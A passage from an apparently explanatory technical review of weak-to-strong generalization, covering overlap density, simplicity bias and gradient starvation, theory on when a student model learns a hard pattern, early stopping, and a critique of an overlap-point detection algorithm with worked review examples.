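| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

Expansion was strong for negative reviews, and the student corrected most of its supervisor's errors on them. Expansion was weaker for positive reviews, where the bound did not guarantee an improvement and the worst student was slightly less accurate than the rules. Over five runs, the student averaged 69.1% accuracy on positive reviews, compared with 67.1% for the rules, but its accuracy varied between runs by more than this difference.

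On reviews that the rules left unlabelled, the calculated bounds were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones, while the actual errors were 16% and 29%. The theory's figures were reasonable in all four cases, which is encouraging, but this is a small test.

The calculated figures are also not strict guarantees. Five training runs probably miss the worst subset, which makes the estimate of $c$ too high, but generating only one neighbour for each review can make the estimate too low. Lang and colleagues left out the term for points where the student is not robust, so the true bounds would be higher unless the student was robust everywhere.

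The experiment on labelled reviews measured expansion between texts that all contained one of the rule words. The overlap theorem needs expansion from texts with both patterns to texts with only the hard one, which is a different and possibly harder step. In their main experiments, Shin and colleagues varied the share of detected overlap points and measured the student's accuracy, but $c$ can't be inferred from those results. To estimate $c$, researchers would have to remove the easy pattern from overlap points without changing the hard one. With word rules, this can be as simple as deleting a word such as "Incredible". When the supervisor is a language model, they would first need to know which features it relies on.

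## When gradient descent learns the hard pattern

The easy pattern alone predicts the weak label on an overlap point, so also learning the hard pattern may do little to reduce a student model's errors. Whether the student still learns it depends on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that most quickly reduces its loss, a measure of its errors on the training labels.

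### How an easy pattern can block a hard one

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns rather than complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this bias can be extreme. They measured a pattern's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs to separate the classes using that pattern alone. The simplest boundary is a single straight line.

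In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Every image in one class contained a zero and a car, and every image in the other contained a one and a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digits. Replacing the photographs with random ones had almost no effect on the networks' outputs, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

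Every image in this dataset is an overlap point. A supervisor that could read only digits would label all of them correctly, so training on the dataset amounts to weak-to-strong training with perfect labels and an overlap density of 100%. The networks still learned nothing useful about the hard pattern. A high overlap density is therefore not enough to make a student learn the hard pattern, even when it is capable of doing so.

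Simplicity bias can also lead networks to rely on a simple feature when a complex one would be more accurate. Shah and colleagues created artificial data with one simple feature that could predict 95% of labels and several complex features that could each predict all of them. The networks relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, but reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature.

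One explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed a more general theory. With the usual classification loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. This probability is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once the easy pattern lets the model give the training label a probability of 0.99, the wrong label's probability is 0.01, and the example has a fiftieth of its original effect. If the model has not learned the hard pattern by then, the example does little to teach it.

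Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified network with two features whose learning interacts. Making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In their example with points on a plane, a network used both horizontal and vertical position when horizontal position almost separated two classes. When they shifted the points slightly so that horizontal position separated the classes completely, the network stopped using vertical position. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not make the network use it again, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it kept the easy feature from making the network so confident.

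Simplicity bias still appears in recent work. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image networks often use a few coarse features instead of many fine ones that predict the label better. The bias can be avoided, though. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task with digits and photographs and describes a way to find networks that use the photographs.

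The training algorithm also affects which patterns a model learns. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They proved that, on artificial data with a simple and a more complex feature, gradient descent learns only the simple one, while a simplified form of Adam learns both. Adam also did better on six image and text datasets with misleading shortcuts. However, using Adam made no difference in Pezeshki and colleagues' example, so it does not always help.

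### More data and more common shortcuts

Could a larger dataset make the hard pattern worth learning? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A model $p$ has a total cost of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its imperfect predictions. If a complex model takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, it becomes the cheaper choice after 2,000 examples. In tests with coloured digits, networks moved from simple features to more complex ones largely as this theory predicts.

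When the labels are weak, adding more data may never make the hard pattern worth learning, because the easy pattern already predicts the weak label on overlap points and the hard pattern barely improves the prediction. Marty and colleagues also describe an upper limit on the useful amount of data, beyond which a learner picks up complex but unreliable cues. The counterpart in weak-to-strong training is a student with so much data that it learns the supervisor's own rule.

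A study from July 2026 found that making a shortcut more common can help. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gave the right answer, and then tested the models on examples where it was always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 training runs reached a perfect score on this test at some point:

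| Share of examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

Their explanation starts from the same process as gradient starvation. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the 90% of examples that fit it have almost no further effect on the weights. The other 10% still produce large errors, so they dominate the gradient. In the larger model, the combined effect of this 10% was about 17 times that of the majority by the end of training, which seems to have pushed the model toward the true rule. The smaller model stayed with the shortcut, apparently because it lacked the capacity to learn a second rule.

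Model size had no consistent effect. On one of the four tasks, a one-layer model did better than every two-layer model. Some successes were temporary, especially with a stronger penalty on large weights.

More importantly, the minority examples in this study had correct labels. In weak-to-strong training, the examples that an easy pattern cannot explain are mostly hard-only points, and the supervisor's labels for them are guesses. If these points dominate the gradient, they may move the student away from the correct answers.

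### A model in which the student learns both patterns

Oh and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) analysed this problem by following gradient descent step by step. In their three-patch examples, each patch is a list of $d$ numbers, and the noise has standard deviation of about $\sigma_p$ per number. Each class $y$ has an easy signal $\mu_y$ and a hard signal $\pm\nu_y$, with both signs equally common. The shares of easy-only, hard-only and overlap points are $p_e$, $p_h$ and $p_b$, so $p_b$ is the overlap density.

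The linear supervisor is a convolutional neural network (CNN) that applies the same filter, a list of weights, to each of three patches and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines the class.

Oh and colleagues' proof that this supervisor can only guess on hard-only data considers two cases:

- **The two hard signals have opposite signs.** They cancel out, so the output depends only on the noise, which is equally likely to be positive or negative.
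- **The two hard signals have the same sign.** Reversing the signs of both signals and the noise gives another example that is equally likely and belongs to the same class. The supervisor's output also changes sign, so it classifies one of the two examples correctly and the other incorrectly.

Oh and colleagues also prove that a trained supervisor makes very few errors on the other points, so its overall error rate is about $p_h/2$.

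The student is a CNN with many filters for each class. It passes each filter's result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so separate filters can handle $\nu_y$ and $-\nu_y$. Because the initial weights are small and random, about half of the filters respond to $\nu_y$ at the start and about half to $-\nu_y$.

Oh and colleagues' student processes each patch separately, so the easy signal cannot switch on a filter's response to the hard one. This may explain why gradient descent learns the hard pattern here, whereas it learned only the simple feature in Vasudeva and colleagues' example. There, the simple and complex features enter each unit together. Once the simple feature determines whether a unit is active, the unit responds to both signs of the complex feature, and their effects on its weights cancel.

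The theorems also require the overlap density $p_b$ to exceed the share of hard-only points $p_h$ by a large constant factor, and to be high enough for the hard signal to stand out from the noise. Correctly labelled overlap points then far outnumber wrongly labelled hard-only ones. This formalizes Shin and colleagues' claim that models learn the hard pattern from overlap points.

### How overlap density affects the amount of data needed

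The first result for the student, Theorem 3.4, applies when data are scarce relative to the noise. The student then fits each weak label mainly by memorizing that example's noise. Oh and colleagues suggest that this makes the student learn more evenly across examples, because the loss on an example depends less on which signals it contains. The easy signal therefore doesn't stop the student from learning from overlap points.

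In this regime, the student eventually fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. It may still do well on new examples (benign overfitting) or do badly (harmful overfitting). Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the boundary between the two by separating the signal a network learns from the noise it memorizes. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed a similar problem for ReLU networks. Oh and colleagues adapted the method to weak labels.

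For a student trained on $n$ examples, the outcome depends on

$$Q = \frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d}$$

where $\|\nu\|$ is the strength of the hard signal. If $Q$ is above some constant, the student's error rate is at most

$$(p_e+p_b)\exp\left(-\frac{n(2p_e+p_b)^2\|\mu\|^4}{C\sigma_p^4 d}\right) + p_h\exp\left(-\frac{Q}{C}\right)$$

for another constant $C$. The first term covers points with the easy signal, and the second covers hard-only points. Both shrink quickly as the amount of data grows. If $Q$ is below a third constant, the error rate is at least $0.12\,p_h$.

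If 30% of points are hard-only, the supervisor's error rate is about 15%, while the lower bound rules out only student error rates below 3.6%. The student therefore cannot come close to perfect accuracy, but the bound still allows it to make far fewer errors than its supervisor.

A rough calculation explains the form of $Q$. Suppose the student classifies a new hard-only point:

1. Its response to the hard signal comes mainly from the $n p_b$ overlap points, and each contributes an amount proportional to $\|\nu\|^2$. The total is about $n p_b\|\nu\|^2$.
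2. The student has also memorized noise from all $n$ examples. Each memorized pattern matches the new point's noise by chance, which adds a random amount of about $\sigma_p^2\sqrt{d}$ in either direction. These amounts partly cancel, so their total grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, to about $\sigma_p^2\sqrt{nd}$.
3. Dividing the first total by the second and squaring the result gives $Q$.

Overlap density is squared in $Q$ because it affects only the signal, whereas more data increases both the signal and the noise. If the density halves, the student needs four times as much data for the same $Q$. For example, 2,000 examples with a density of 30% give the same $Q$ as 8,000 with a density of 15%. The second dataset needs 1,200 overlap points to match the 600 in the first because it also contains many more examples that add noise but no hard signal.

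Unlike the expansion bound, this result contains the overlap density. It also suggests why removing non-overlap examples might help. If we discarded 1,000 of the 1,400 non-overlap examples in the first dataset, the 600 overlap points would make up 60% of the remaining 1,000 examples, and $Q$ would double. This argument goes slightly beyond the theorem, which assumes that training and test data have the same mix. Removing the right examples also requires a reliable way to identify overlap points.

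### Why the gain can disappear

When data are abundant, the student learns signals faster than it memorizes noise. Theorem 3.6 shows that at some early point in training, the student predicts the true label for every training example, including those with wrong weak labels. Its error rate on new data has a bound of the same form as the one above. The student learns the hard signal before the easy one reduces the loss so much that the gradient becomes too small to learn it.

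The theorem does not cover later training, when accuracy in Oh and colleagues' experiments often fell back to the supervisor's level or below. They attribute this to the growing influence of mislabelled hard-only points.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 training examples are overlap points and 300 are hard-only, half of them with wrong labels. An overlap point has one patch with the hard signal, and a hard-only point has two. Each patch affects the hard signal's weight in proportion to the probability that the student gives to the label opposite the weak one. This is 0.5 at first. Once the student gives the true label a probability of 95%, it is 0.05 for correctly labelled points and 0.95 for wrongly labelled ones:

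| Source of the hard signal | Effect at the start | Effect at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 overlap points | +150 | +15 |
| 150 hard-only points with correct labels | +150 | +15 |
| 150 hard-only points with wrong labels | −150 | −285 |
| Total | +150 | −255 |

At the start, the two groups of hard-only points cancel out, and the student learns the hard signal from the overlap points. Later, the wrongly labelled points dominate and the student begins to unlearn that signal. The same shift in influence helped in Chou and Hoang's study because the minority labels were correct.

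More overlap points delay this reversal but do not prevent it. If every example has the same confidence, as in the table, the total turns negative at 67% confidence when overlap and hard-only points are equally common, and at 92% when overlap points are ten times as common.

Early stopping also matters in theories without overlap points. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev et al., 2025) studies networks whose first layer stays random, so training changes only the output weights. The student is stronger because it has more units. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the student's error throughout training. Without early stopping, the student ends up with the teacher's error.

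Even with ideal stopping, the student's squared error cannot fall below the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could have a student with an error of about 0.01. If the teacher has learned almost nothing, its error is close to 1, and so is the student's. In Oh and colleagues' result, by contrast, the student learns a signal that its supervisor cannot use, because overlap points provide a correlation between the easy and hard patterns. The random-feature model lacks such a correlation because it divides the target into uncorrelated parts, so labels based on one part carry no information about another.

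In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training. Burns and colleagues needed true labels to find the best stopping point. Oh and colleagues' stopping time depends on the strength of the easy signal and how often it appears, which are unknown for real data. A validation set with weak labels can be misleading. If the supervisor is 85% accurate, a perfect student agrees with 85% of its labels, while a student that copies every mistake agrees with all of them.

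### The simulation and the digit test

Oh and colleagues ran a simulation with $d = 2000$, $\sigma_p = 0.1$, $\|\mu\| = 0.4$ and $\|\nu\| = 0.35$. The data were 40% easy-only, 30% hard-only and 30% overlap points. The supervisor was 85.1% accurate, almost exactly what it would score by guessing on the hard-only points and getting everything else right.

With these settings, $Q$ is about $0.00675\,n$. The table compares it with the results for three training sets:

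| Examples ($n$) | $Q$ | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Stayed close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Ended above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Became nearly perfect early on, then fell |

The student with 75 examples fitted all its weak labels but gained almost nothing on new data. With 20,000 examples, the student at first matched the weak labels about as often as the supervisor was right, as expected if it gave the true answer even when the label was wrong. It then matched the weak labels more often as its test accuracy fell.

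The three outcomes match the theory, although $Q$ alone does not predict the third. The regime with abundant data has its own threshold, proportional to $\sigma_p^2 d/(p_b\|\nu\|^2)$, which is about 540 here. The theorems do not specify their constants, so they could not have been used to predict that 75 examples would be too few and 2,000 enough.

The simulation also falls outside the conditions of the proofs. The proofs require overlap points to be many times more common than hard-only ones, but here the two were equally common. They also require $d$ to be larger than the square of the number of examples used to train the supervisor. With 5,000 such examples, $d$ would have to exceed 25 million, but it was 2,000. For the student, the scarce-data regime covers at most about 110 examples, so Theorem 3.4 does not apply to the run with 2,000 student examples. The same behaviour therefore seems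 to occur more widely than the proofs guarantee.

A second test used handwritten digits from MNIST. Oh and colleagues dimmed the digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their original brightness, replaced the border of each image with noise, and joined images in pairs whose digits were both even or both odd. The models had to classify each pair as even or odd. A pair with two bright digits was an easy-only point, a pair with two dark digits was a hard-only point, and a pair with one of each was an overlap point.

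The supervisor was a small network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a larger CNN. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Examples for the student | Supervisor | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | +2.04 |
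| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | +0.69 |

The average gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts for students trained to the end. But the student's accuracy varied greatly between runs, and only the gain at 1,000 examples is clearly larger than this variation. The loss at 500 examples could easily be due to chance, and the decline after 1,500 is at most weak evidence of a real drop. The table gives results only after 300 passes through the data, so it does not show whether stopping earlier would have preserved a larger gain.

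The digits also don't fit the model perfectly. If all digits are equally common and the pairs are random, about 36% of the examples have two dark digits. The supervisor's 86% accuracy then means it got at least 61% of these right, so it was not purely guessing. Oh and colleagues also trained both networks with Adam, but their theorems are about gradient descent. Given Vasudeva and colleagues' results, Adam may have made the hard pattern easier to learn.

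Both tests varied the amount of data but kept the overlap density fixed, so they do not check the prediction that halving the density requires four times the data. Testing it would require training sets that vary in both density and size.

### From small networks to language models

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that Oh and colleagues' student differs from a language model in its architecture and is not pretrained. In their own analysis, pretraining has already narrowed the search for a useful feature from $d$ dimensions to a much smaller number, $s$. The number of steps the student then needs to find the feature grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and does not depend on $d$. This suggests that a pretrained student could need far less data than one starting from random weights. However, their supervisor already uses nearly the right feature,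 so the analysis does not explain how a student learns a pattern that its supervisor misses.

The language-model students in Shin and colleagues' experiments are linear probes, so they can learn the hard pattern only if it is already accessible in the activations. The two signs of Oh and colleagues' hard signal would cancel for these probes, as they do for the linear supervisor. Gradient starvation is still possible, because a probe can become confident using the easy features before it gives much weight to the hard ones.

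## Detecting overlap points without labels

Real examples are not marked with the patterns they contain, so a developer has to detect overlap points before selecting them. Knowing which weak labels are correct would not identify these points, because both models can label easy-only points and overlap points correctly. Shin and colleagues rely on two indirect signs. The supervisor should have low confidence on examples that lack the easy pattern, and examples with the hard pattern should resemble those low-confidence examples. Their detection procedure, Algorithm 2, needs only the examples and the supervisor's predictions.

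### The confidence cut and the similarity cut

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Record the supervisor's confidence in its label for each example.
2. Sort the examples by confidence and look for the point where confidence jumps. The examples below the jump form the hard-only group, $H$.
3. Give every other example $x_i$ an overlap score, its largest absolute similarity to any member of that group:

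$$s_i = \max_{x_h \in H} |x_i^\top x_h|$$

4. Sort these scores and look for a jump again. The examples above it are the detected overlap points, and the rest are easy-only.

The similarity $x_i^\top x_h$ is an inner product, which multiplies the matching features of two examples and adds up the results. In the data model without noise, an easy-only point and a hard-only point have no nonzero features in common, so their inner product is zero. An overlap point and a hard-only point both have a hard block, so their inner product is usually nonzero.

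Shin and colleagues find the jumps with binary segmentation, a change-point detection method that looks for places where the statistical properties of a sequence shift. They ran it with the Python package described in *ruptures* (2018). With the package's default settings, the method tries different places to cut the sequence in two and keeps the cut that most reduces the sum of squared distances between each value and the average of its piece. It can then cut the resulting pieces in the same way, but Algorithm 2 needs only one threshold at a time.

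### Eight reviews by hand

Suppose eight film reviews each have one easy feature and one hard feature. Positive numbers indicate a positive review and negative numbers a negative one, with a little noise. The supervisor uses only the easy feature, and its confidence grows with the size of that feature.

| Review | Easy feature | Hard feature | True kind | Confidence | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
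| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | Easy-only | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | −1.8 | 0.2 | Easy-only | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.5 | Overlap | 0.96 | 2.62 |
| D | −2.0 | −1.8 | Overlap | 0.95 | 3.08 |
| E | 1.6 | 1.2 | Overlap | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| F | 0.1 | 1.6 | Hard-only | 0.54 | |
| G | −0.2 | −1.4 | Hard-only | 0.57 | |
| H | 0.3 | 1.0 | Hard-only | 0.61 | |

From lowest to highest, the confidences are 0.54, 0.57, 0.61, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96. Their squared distances from the overall average add up to 0.261. A cut between 0.61 and 0.92, with distances measured from each group's own average, reduces the total to 0.003, while a cut one place earlier or later leaves more than 0.09. The hard-only group is therefore the three examples below the cut, F, G and H.

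Review C's inner product with F is $2.2 \times 0.1 + 1.5 \times 1.6 = 2.62$. With G it is −2.54 and with H it is 2.16. C's overlap score is the largest absolute value of the three, 2.62. Review D scores 3.08 because its inner product with F, which has the opposite sentiment, is −3.08. The score uses absolute values because the hard pattern has opposite signs in the two classes and the algorithm does not know the true class of any example.

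The five scores in order are 0.34, 0.70, 2.08, 2.62 and 3.08. The best cut, between 0.70 and 2.08, reduces the total squared distance from 5.72 to 0.57. It correctly identifies C, D and E as the overlap points, so the estimated overlap density is three in eight.

### A cut that nearly always finds something

What happens when a dataset has no overlap points depends on when the search stops. *Binary segmentation (Binseg)*, a page in the ruptures package's documentation, describes three stopping rules. The user can fix the number of cuts, set a penalty that each cut's improvement must exceed, or set an error level below which the search stops.

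In the ruptures source code, a search for one cut always returns one if the list is long enough, even if the cut brings little improvement. A search with a penalty or an error limit can return none. Shin and colleagues name the method and the package but not the stopping rule. Algorithm 2 needs exactly one threshold at each stage, which suggests that they fixed the number of cuts. If so, the algorithm would report overlap points in any dataset of reasonable size.

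A penalty might not prevent this, because the algorithm sorts the scores first, so their average always rises from one end of the list to the other. Change-point methods usually work on sequences with a meaningful order, such as measurements over time, where the average may stay the same. For 1,000 scores from a single bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the best cut is in the middle and improves the total by about $637\sigma^2$, while the penalty in the documentation's example, $\sigma^2 \log n$, would be only about $6.9\sigma^2$. The search would therefore split one group in two and label half of it as overlap points.

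One possible check is the share of the squared distance that the cut removes. A cut through a single bell curve removes about 64%, and a cut through evenly spread scores removes 75%. In the eight-review example, the confidence cut removed 99% and the similarity cut 90%. A share closer to 64% or 75% would suggest that the scores do not form two groups and would be a reason to distrust the estimated density. Shin and colleagues report no such check. They detected all three kinds of point in every real dataset they used, but the algorithm could give that result even if some of the kinds were missing.

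The package's default settings can also change the result on small samples. To save time, the search tests only every fifth position, and it requires at least three examples on each side of the cut. With the eight reviews, it would test only the cut after the fifth-lowest confidence and put B and E in the hard-only group. The hand calculation tested every position instead. With thousands of examples, testing every fifth position makes little difference.

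### Similarity between activations

For the experiments on real data, Shin and colleagues replaced the inner product with cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths and has an absolute value between 0 and 1. This keeps an example from getting a high score just because its features are large. With neural networks, they compared last-layer activations instead of raw inputs because these gave a clearer signal. In a later test with raw inputs and a student built from decision trees, the results were noisier.

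They also tried Euclidean distance, and the mean, median and 75th percentile in place of the maximum, but give no figures for the comparison. For future work they suggest influence functions, which estimate how much one training example affects a model's predictions. They also mention K-means clustering as another way to set the thresholds. K-means with two groups minimises the same sum of squared distances as a single cut with the package's default settings, so it would also find two groups where only one exists.

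Activations reflect much more than the two patterns. Two reviews of the same horror film may have similar activations because they mention the same actors and scenes. If the supervisor has low confidence in its label for one of them, the other may get a high overlap score without containing the hard pattern. The algorithm cannot separate similarities that are relevant to the label from those that are not.

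### What Theorem 4.2 guarantees

Shin and colleagues support the similarity score with a theorem about the Gaussian data from their synthetic experiments. It compares one random overlap point and one random easy-only point by their inner products with the same random hard-only point, where all three have the same true label. On average, the overlap point's inner product is higher by $\|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^2$, the squared strength of the hard pattern. The probability that the easy-only point nevertheless scores at least as high is at most

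$$\exp\left(-\min\left(\frac{3\|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^4}{16dc^2 + 18c\|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^2},\ \frac{\|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^2}{8c}\right)\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $c$ is the variance of the noise in each one. The proof has three steps:

1. Subtract the easy-only point from the overlap point. Their average easy features cancel, which leaves the hard pattern plus noise with variance $2c$.
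2. Take the inner product of this difference with the hard-only point. Both contain the hard pattern, so the result averages $\|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^2$.
3. Use a standard inequality for sums of products of Gaussian variables to limit the chance that noise pushes the result to zero or below.

The synthetic experiments used $d = 40$, with 20 hard features whose average values came from a uniform distribution. If that distribution ran from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1, $\|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^2$ would be about 6.67. The table shows the bound for this value, together with an estimate of the actual probability that treats the result in step 3 as roughly bell-shaped:

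| Noise variance $c$ | Bound on the probability of a wrong ranking | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

At $c = 5$, the value used in the synthetic experiments, the bound is loose and gives almost no information. The estimate, however, shows that the ranking is only slightly better than chance at this noise level. The synthetic results on how overlap points help did not depend on this ranking, so they are not evidence that the detector works.

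For a given noise level, more features also make the ranking harder. To keep the first term in the bound from shrinking, $\|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^2$ has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. This could be a problem for a language model with thousands of activations if few of them reflect the hard pattern.

The theorem also describes a simpler comparison than the algorithm's, since the algorithm takes the largest absolute inner product over the hard-only group. With low noise, taking the maximum helps because an overlap point needs only one good match. With high noise, the maximum is more likely to come from a chance match. At $c = 5$, noise alone gives an easy-only point's inner products a standard deviation of about 32. Over 100 hard-only points, the largest in absolute value would typically be around 90, which makes an average advantage of 6.67 hard to see.

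### The claim of perfect hard-only detection

Theorem 4.2 takes the hard-only group as given. Shin and colleagues argue that the confidence cut detects this group perfectly when the threshold is 0.5. A hard-only point has zeros for all its easy features, so a logistic regression without a constant term gives each label a probability of exactly 0.5.

But in the Gaussian model used for the theorem, the easy features of hard-only points contain noise, so the supervisor's confidence on these points is almost never exactly 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would find none of them.

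A higher threshold can work if the noise is low, but at $c = 5$ the two groups' confidences overlap heavily. Suppose the easy pattern is as strong as the hard one and the supervisor gives the easy features the best possible weights. If we pick one hard-only point and one point with the easy pattern at random, the supervisor will be more confident about the hard-only point about a third of the time. At $c = 0.1$, this would almost never happen.

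The similarity cut is unlikely to remove these confident guesses. A hard-only point that passes the confidence cut resembles the other hard-only points, so it tends to get a high overlap score. The algorithm would then select it as an overlap point, even though its label is little better than a guess.

### How detection errors affect the student

Shin and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter by adding them deliberately. They started with 100 easy-only, 500 hard-only and 10 overlap points, and added overlap points ten at a time. The student trained on as many points as there were overlap points, but a fraction $\epsilon$ of its training points were not overlap points. With 100 overlap points and $\epsilon = 0.3$, for example, the student trained on 70 overlap points and 30 other points.

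The three versions of the experiment differed in what replaced the overlap points:

- **Hard errors.** All the mistakes were hard-only points. The student needed many more examples to reach the same accuracy, because the labels on these points were random.
- **Easy errors.** All the mistakes were easy-only points. They did little harm at low error rates, but accuracy fell significantly when $\epsilon$ was 0.3 or more.
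- **Mixed errors.** Half the mistakes were of each kind. These also made the student need more data.

Shin and colleagues argue that frequent easy errors do damage because they lead the student to give too much weight to the easy features. Checking label accuracy would not reveal this problem, since easy-only points have reliable labels.

The experiment chose the mistaken points at random, which a real detector would not do. A real detector would wrongly select the easy-only points that most resemble the hard-only group, perhaps because they share a topic. It would also wrongly select hard-only points on which the supervisor was confident for the wrong reasons. If a misleading word caused that confidence, the wrong labels would follow a pattern that the student could learn, and they might harm training more than random wrong labels would.

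Overlap points that the algorithm misses reduce the amount of useful training data without adding wrong labels, so a stricter similarity threshold may be worthwhile when overlap points are plentiful.

### Other reasons for low confidence

The algorithm treats the supervisor's low confidence as a sign that the easy pattern is missing. In the blog post, Shin says only that such points are "likely" to lack the patterns the supervisor can easily use. A supervisor might be unsure for several other reasons.

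An example may contain easy patterns that conflict. In the review "Incredible cast, horrible script," the words "incredible" and "horrible" are both easy patterns, but they suggest opposite labels. A label model that combines the two word rules might give each label a probability near 0.5, and the algorithm would then put the review in the hard-only group.

*Learn Before You Judge* (2026) gives a real example of this mixture in hateful meme detection. The study compared memes on which a vision-language model had less than 60% confidence with memes on which it had more than 90%. Recognizing one low-confidence meme as hateful required combining its text, its image and background knowledge, much like a hard-only point. Another low-confidence meme was harmless but contained sensitive words that suggested an attack. Confidence alone would put both in the same group, although only the first clearly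 depends on a harder pattern. These are individual examples, so they do not show how common each kind is.

Some examples have no clear answer. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) studied an AI system that diagnoses Wi-Fi problems from recorded network traffic. Low agreement within the system tended to mark recordings that might not contain enough information for a diagnosis, but it did not predict wrong diagnoses. In Shin and colleagues' terms, such examples may contain neither pattern. The confidence cut would count them as hard-only, and other examples could then get high overlap scores for resembling them.

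Rare wording can cause a more serious problem. Suppose the eight reviews are joined by a ninth, I, which says only "Sublime." Its easy feature is 1.9 and its hard feature is 0. The supervisor labels it correctly, but it has seldom seen the word and has a confidence of only 0.60. The algorithm therefore puts this easy-only review in the hard-only group, which changes the scores of the others:

| Review | True kind | Inner-product score without I | With I | Cosine score without I | With I |
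|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy-only | 0.70 | 3.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| B | Easy-only | 0.34 | 3.42 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| C | Overlap | 2.62 | 4.18 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| D | Overlap | 3.08 | 3.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| E | Overlap | 2.08 | 3.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With inner products, the algorithm now selects A, C and D, so it includes an easy-only review and misses an overlap point. With cosine similarity, it selects only A and B, the two easy-only reviews. One misplaced example can cause these errors because the score uses the maximum. The average absolute inner product would still separate easy-only reviews from overlap points here. The effect would be weaker in real data if easy-only examples had less in common with one another, but a hard-only group of several hundred examples has many chances to include a misplaced one.

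Confidence can also be badly calibrated, meaning it does not match how often the model is right. *CW-BASS v2*, a paper on image segmentation, reports that confidence saturates when the labels come from a model built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. If nearly all confidences are close to 1, small differences between them decide where the cut falls. In the Wi-Fi study, the system's self-reported confidence similarly clustered around 0.95 for both easy and hard cases. That finding may not carry over to Algorithm 2, which uses label probability rather than self-reported confidence.

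CW-BASS v2 handles saturation by measuring the accuracy of confident labels on a held-out set and filtering strictly only if that accuracy is at least as high as the confidence threshold. Developers could do a similar check in weak-to-strong training by setting aside a few of the true labels they already have for training the supervisor.

Even well-calibrated confidence measures only how likely a label is to be right, but the algorithm has to identify which patterns an example contains. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) filtered weak labels by how consistently the supervisor gave the same answer, and found that the remaining labels were more accurate when the filter was stricter. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts whether a weak label is correct from the supervisor's internal activations. Either signal could replace confidence in the first cut. But the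 supervisor's guess on a hard-only point with two possible labels is right about half the time, so a correct label does not prove that an example contains the easy pattern, or show whether it also contains the hard one.

Shin and colleagues judge the detector mainly by whether students improve when they train on more of the points it selects. That is a useful test for a practical method, but students might improve for other reasons, such as cleaner labels. Counting the detector's mistakes on data where each point's kind is known would be a more direct test. The digit pairs that Oh and colleagues built would suit this well. Their supervisor did better than chance on the dark pairs, so the test would also show how well the confidence cut works when the supervisor can partly use the hard pattern.

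## Choosing among data sources

The detector divides any sample into overlap points and the rest, so it also estimates the sample's overlap density. Shin and colleagues use that estimate to decide where to get training data.

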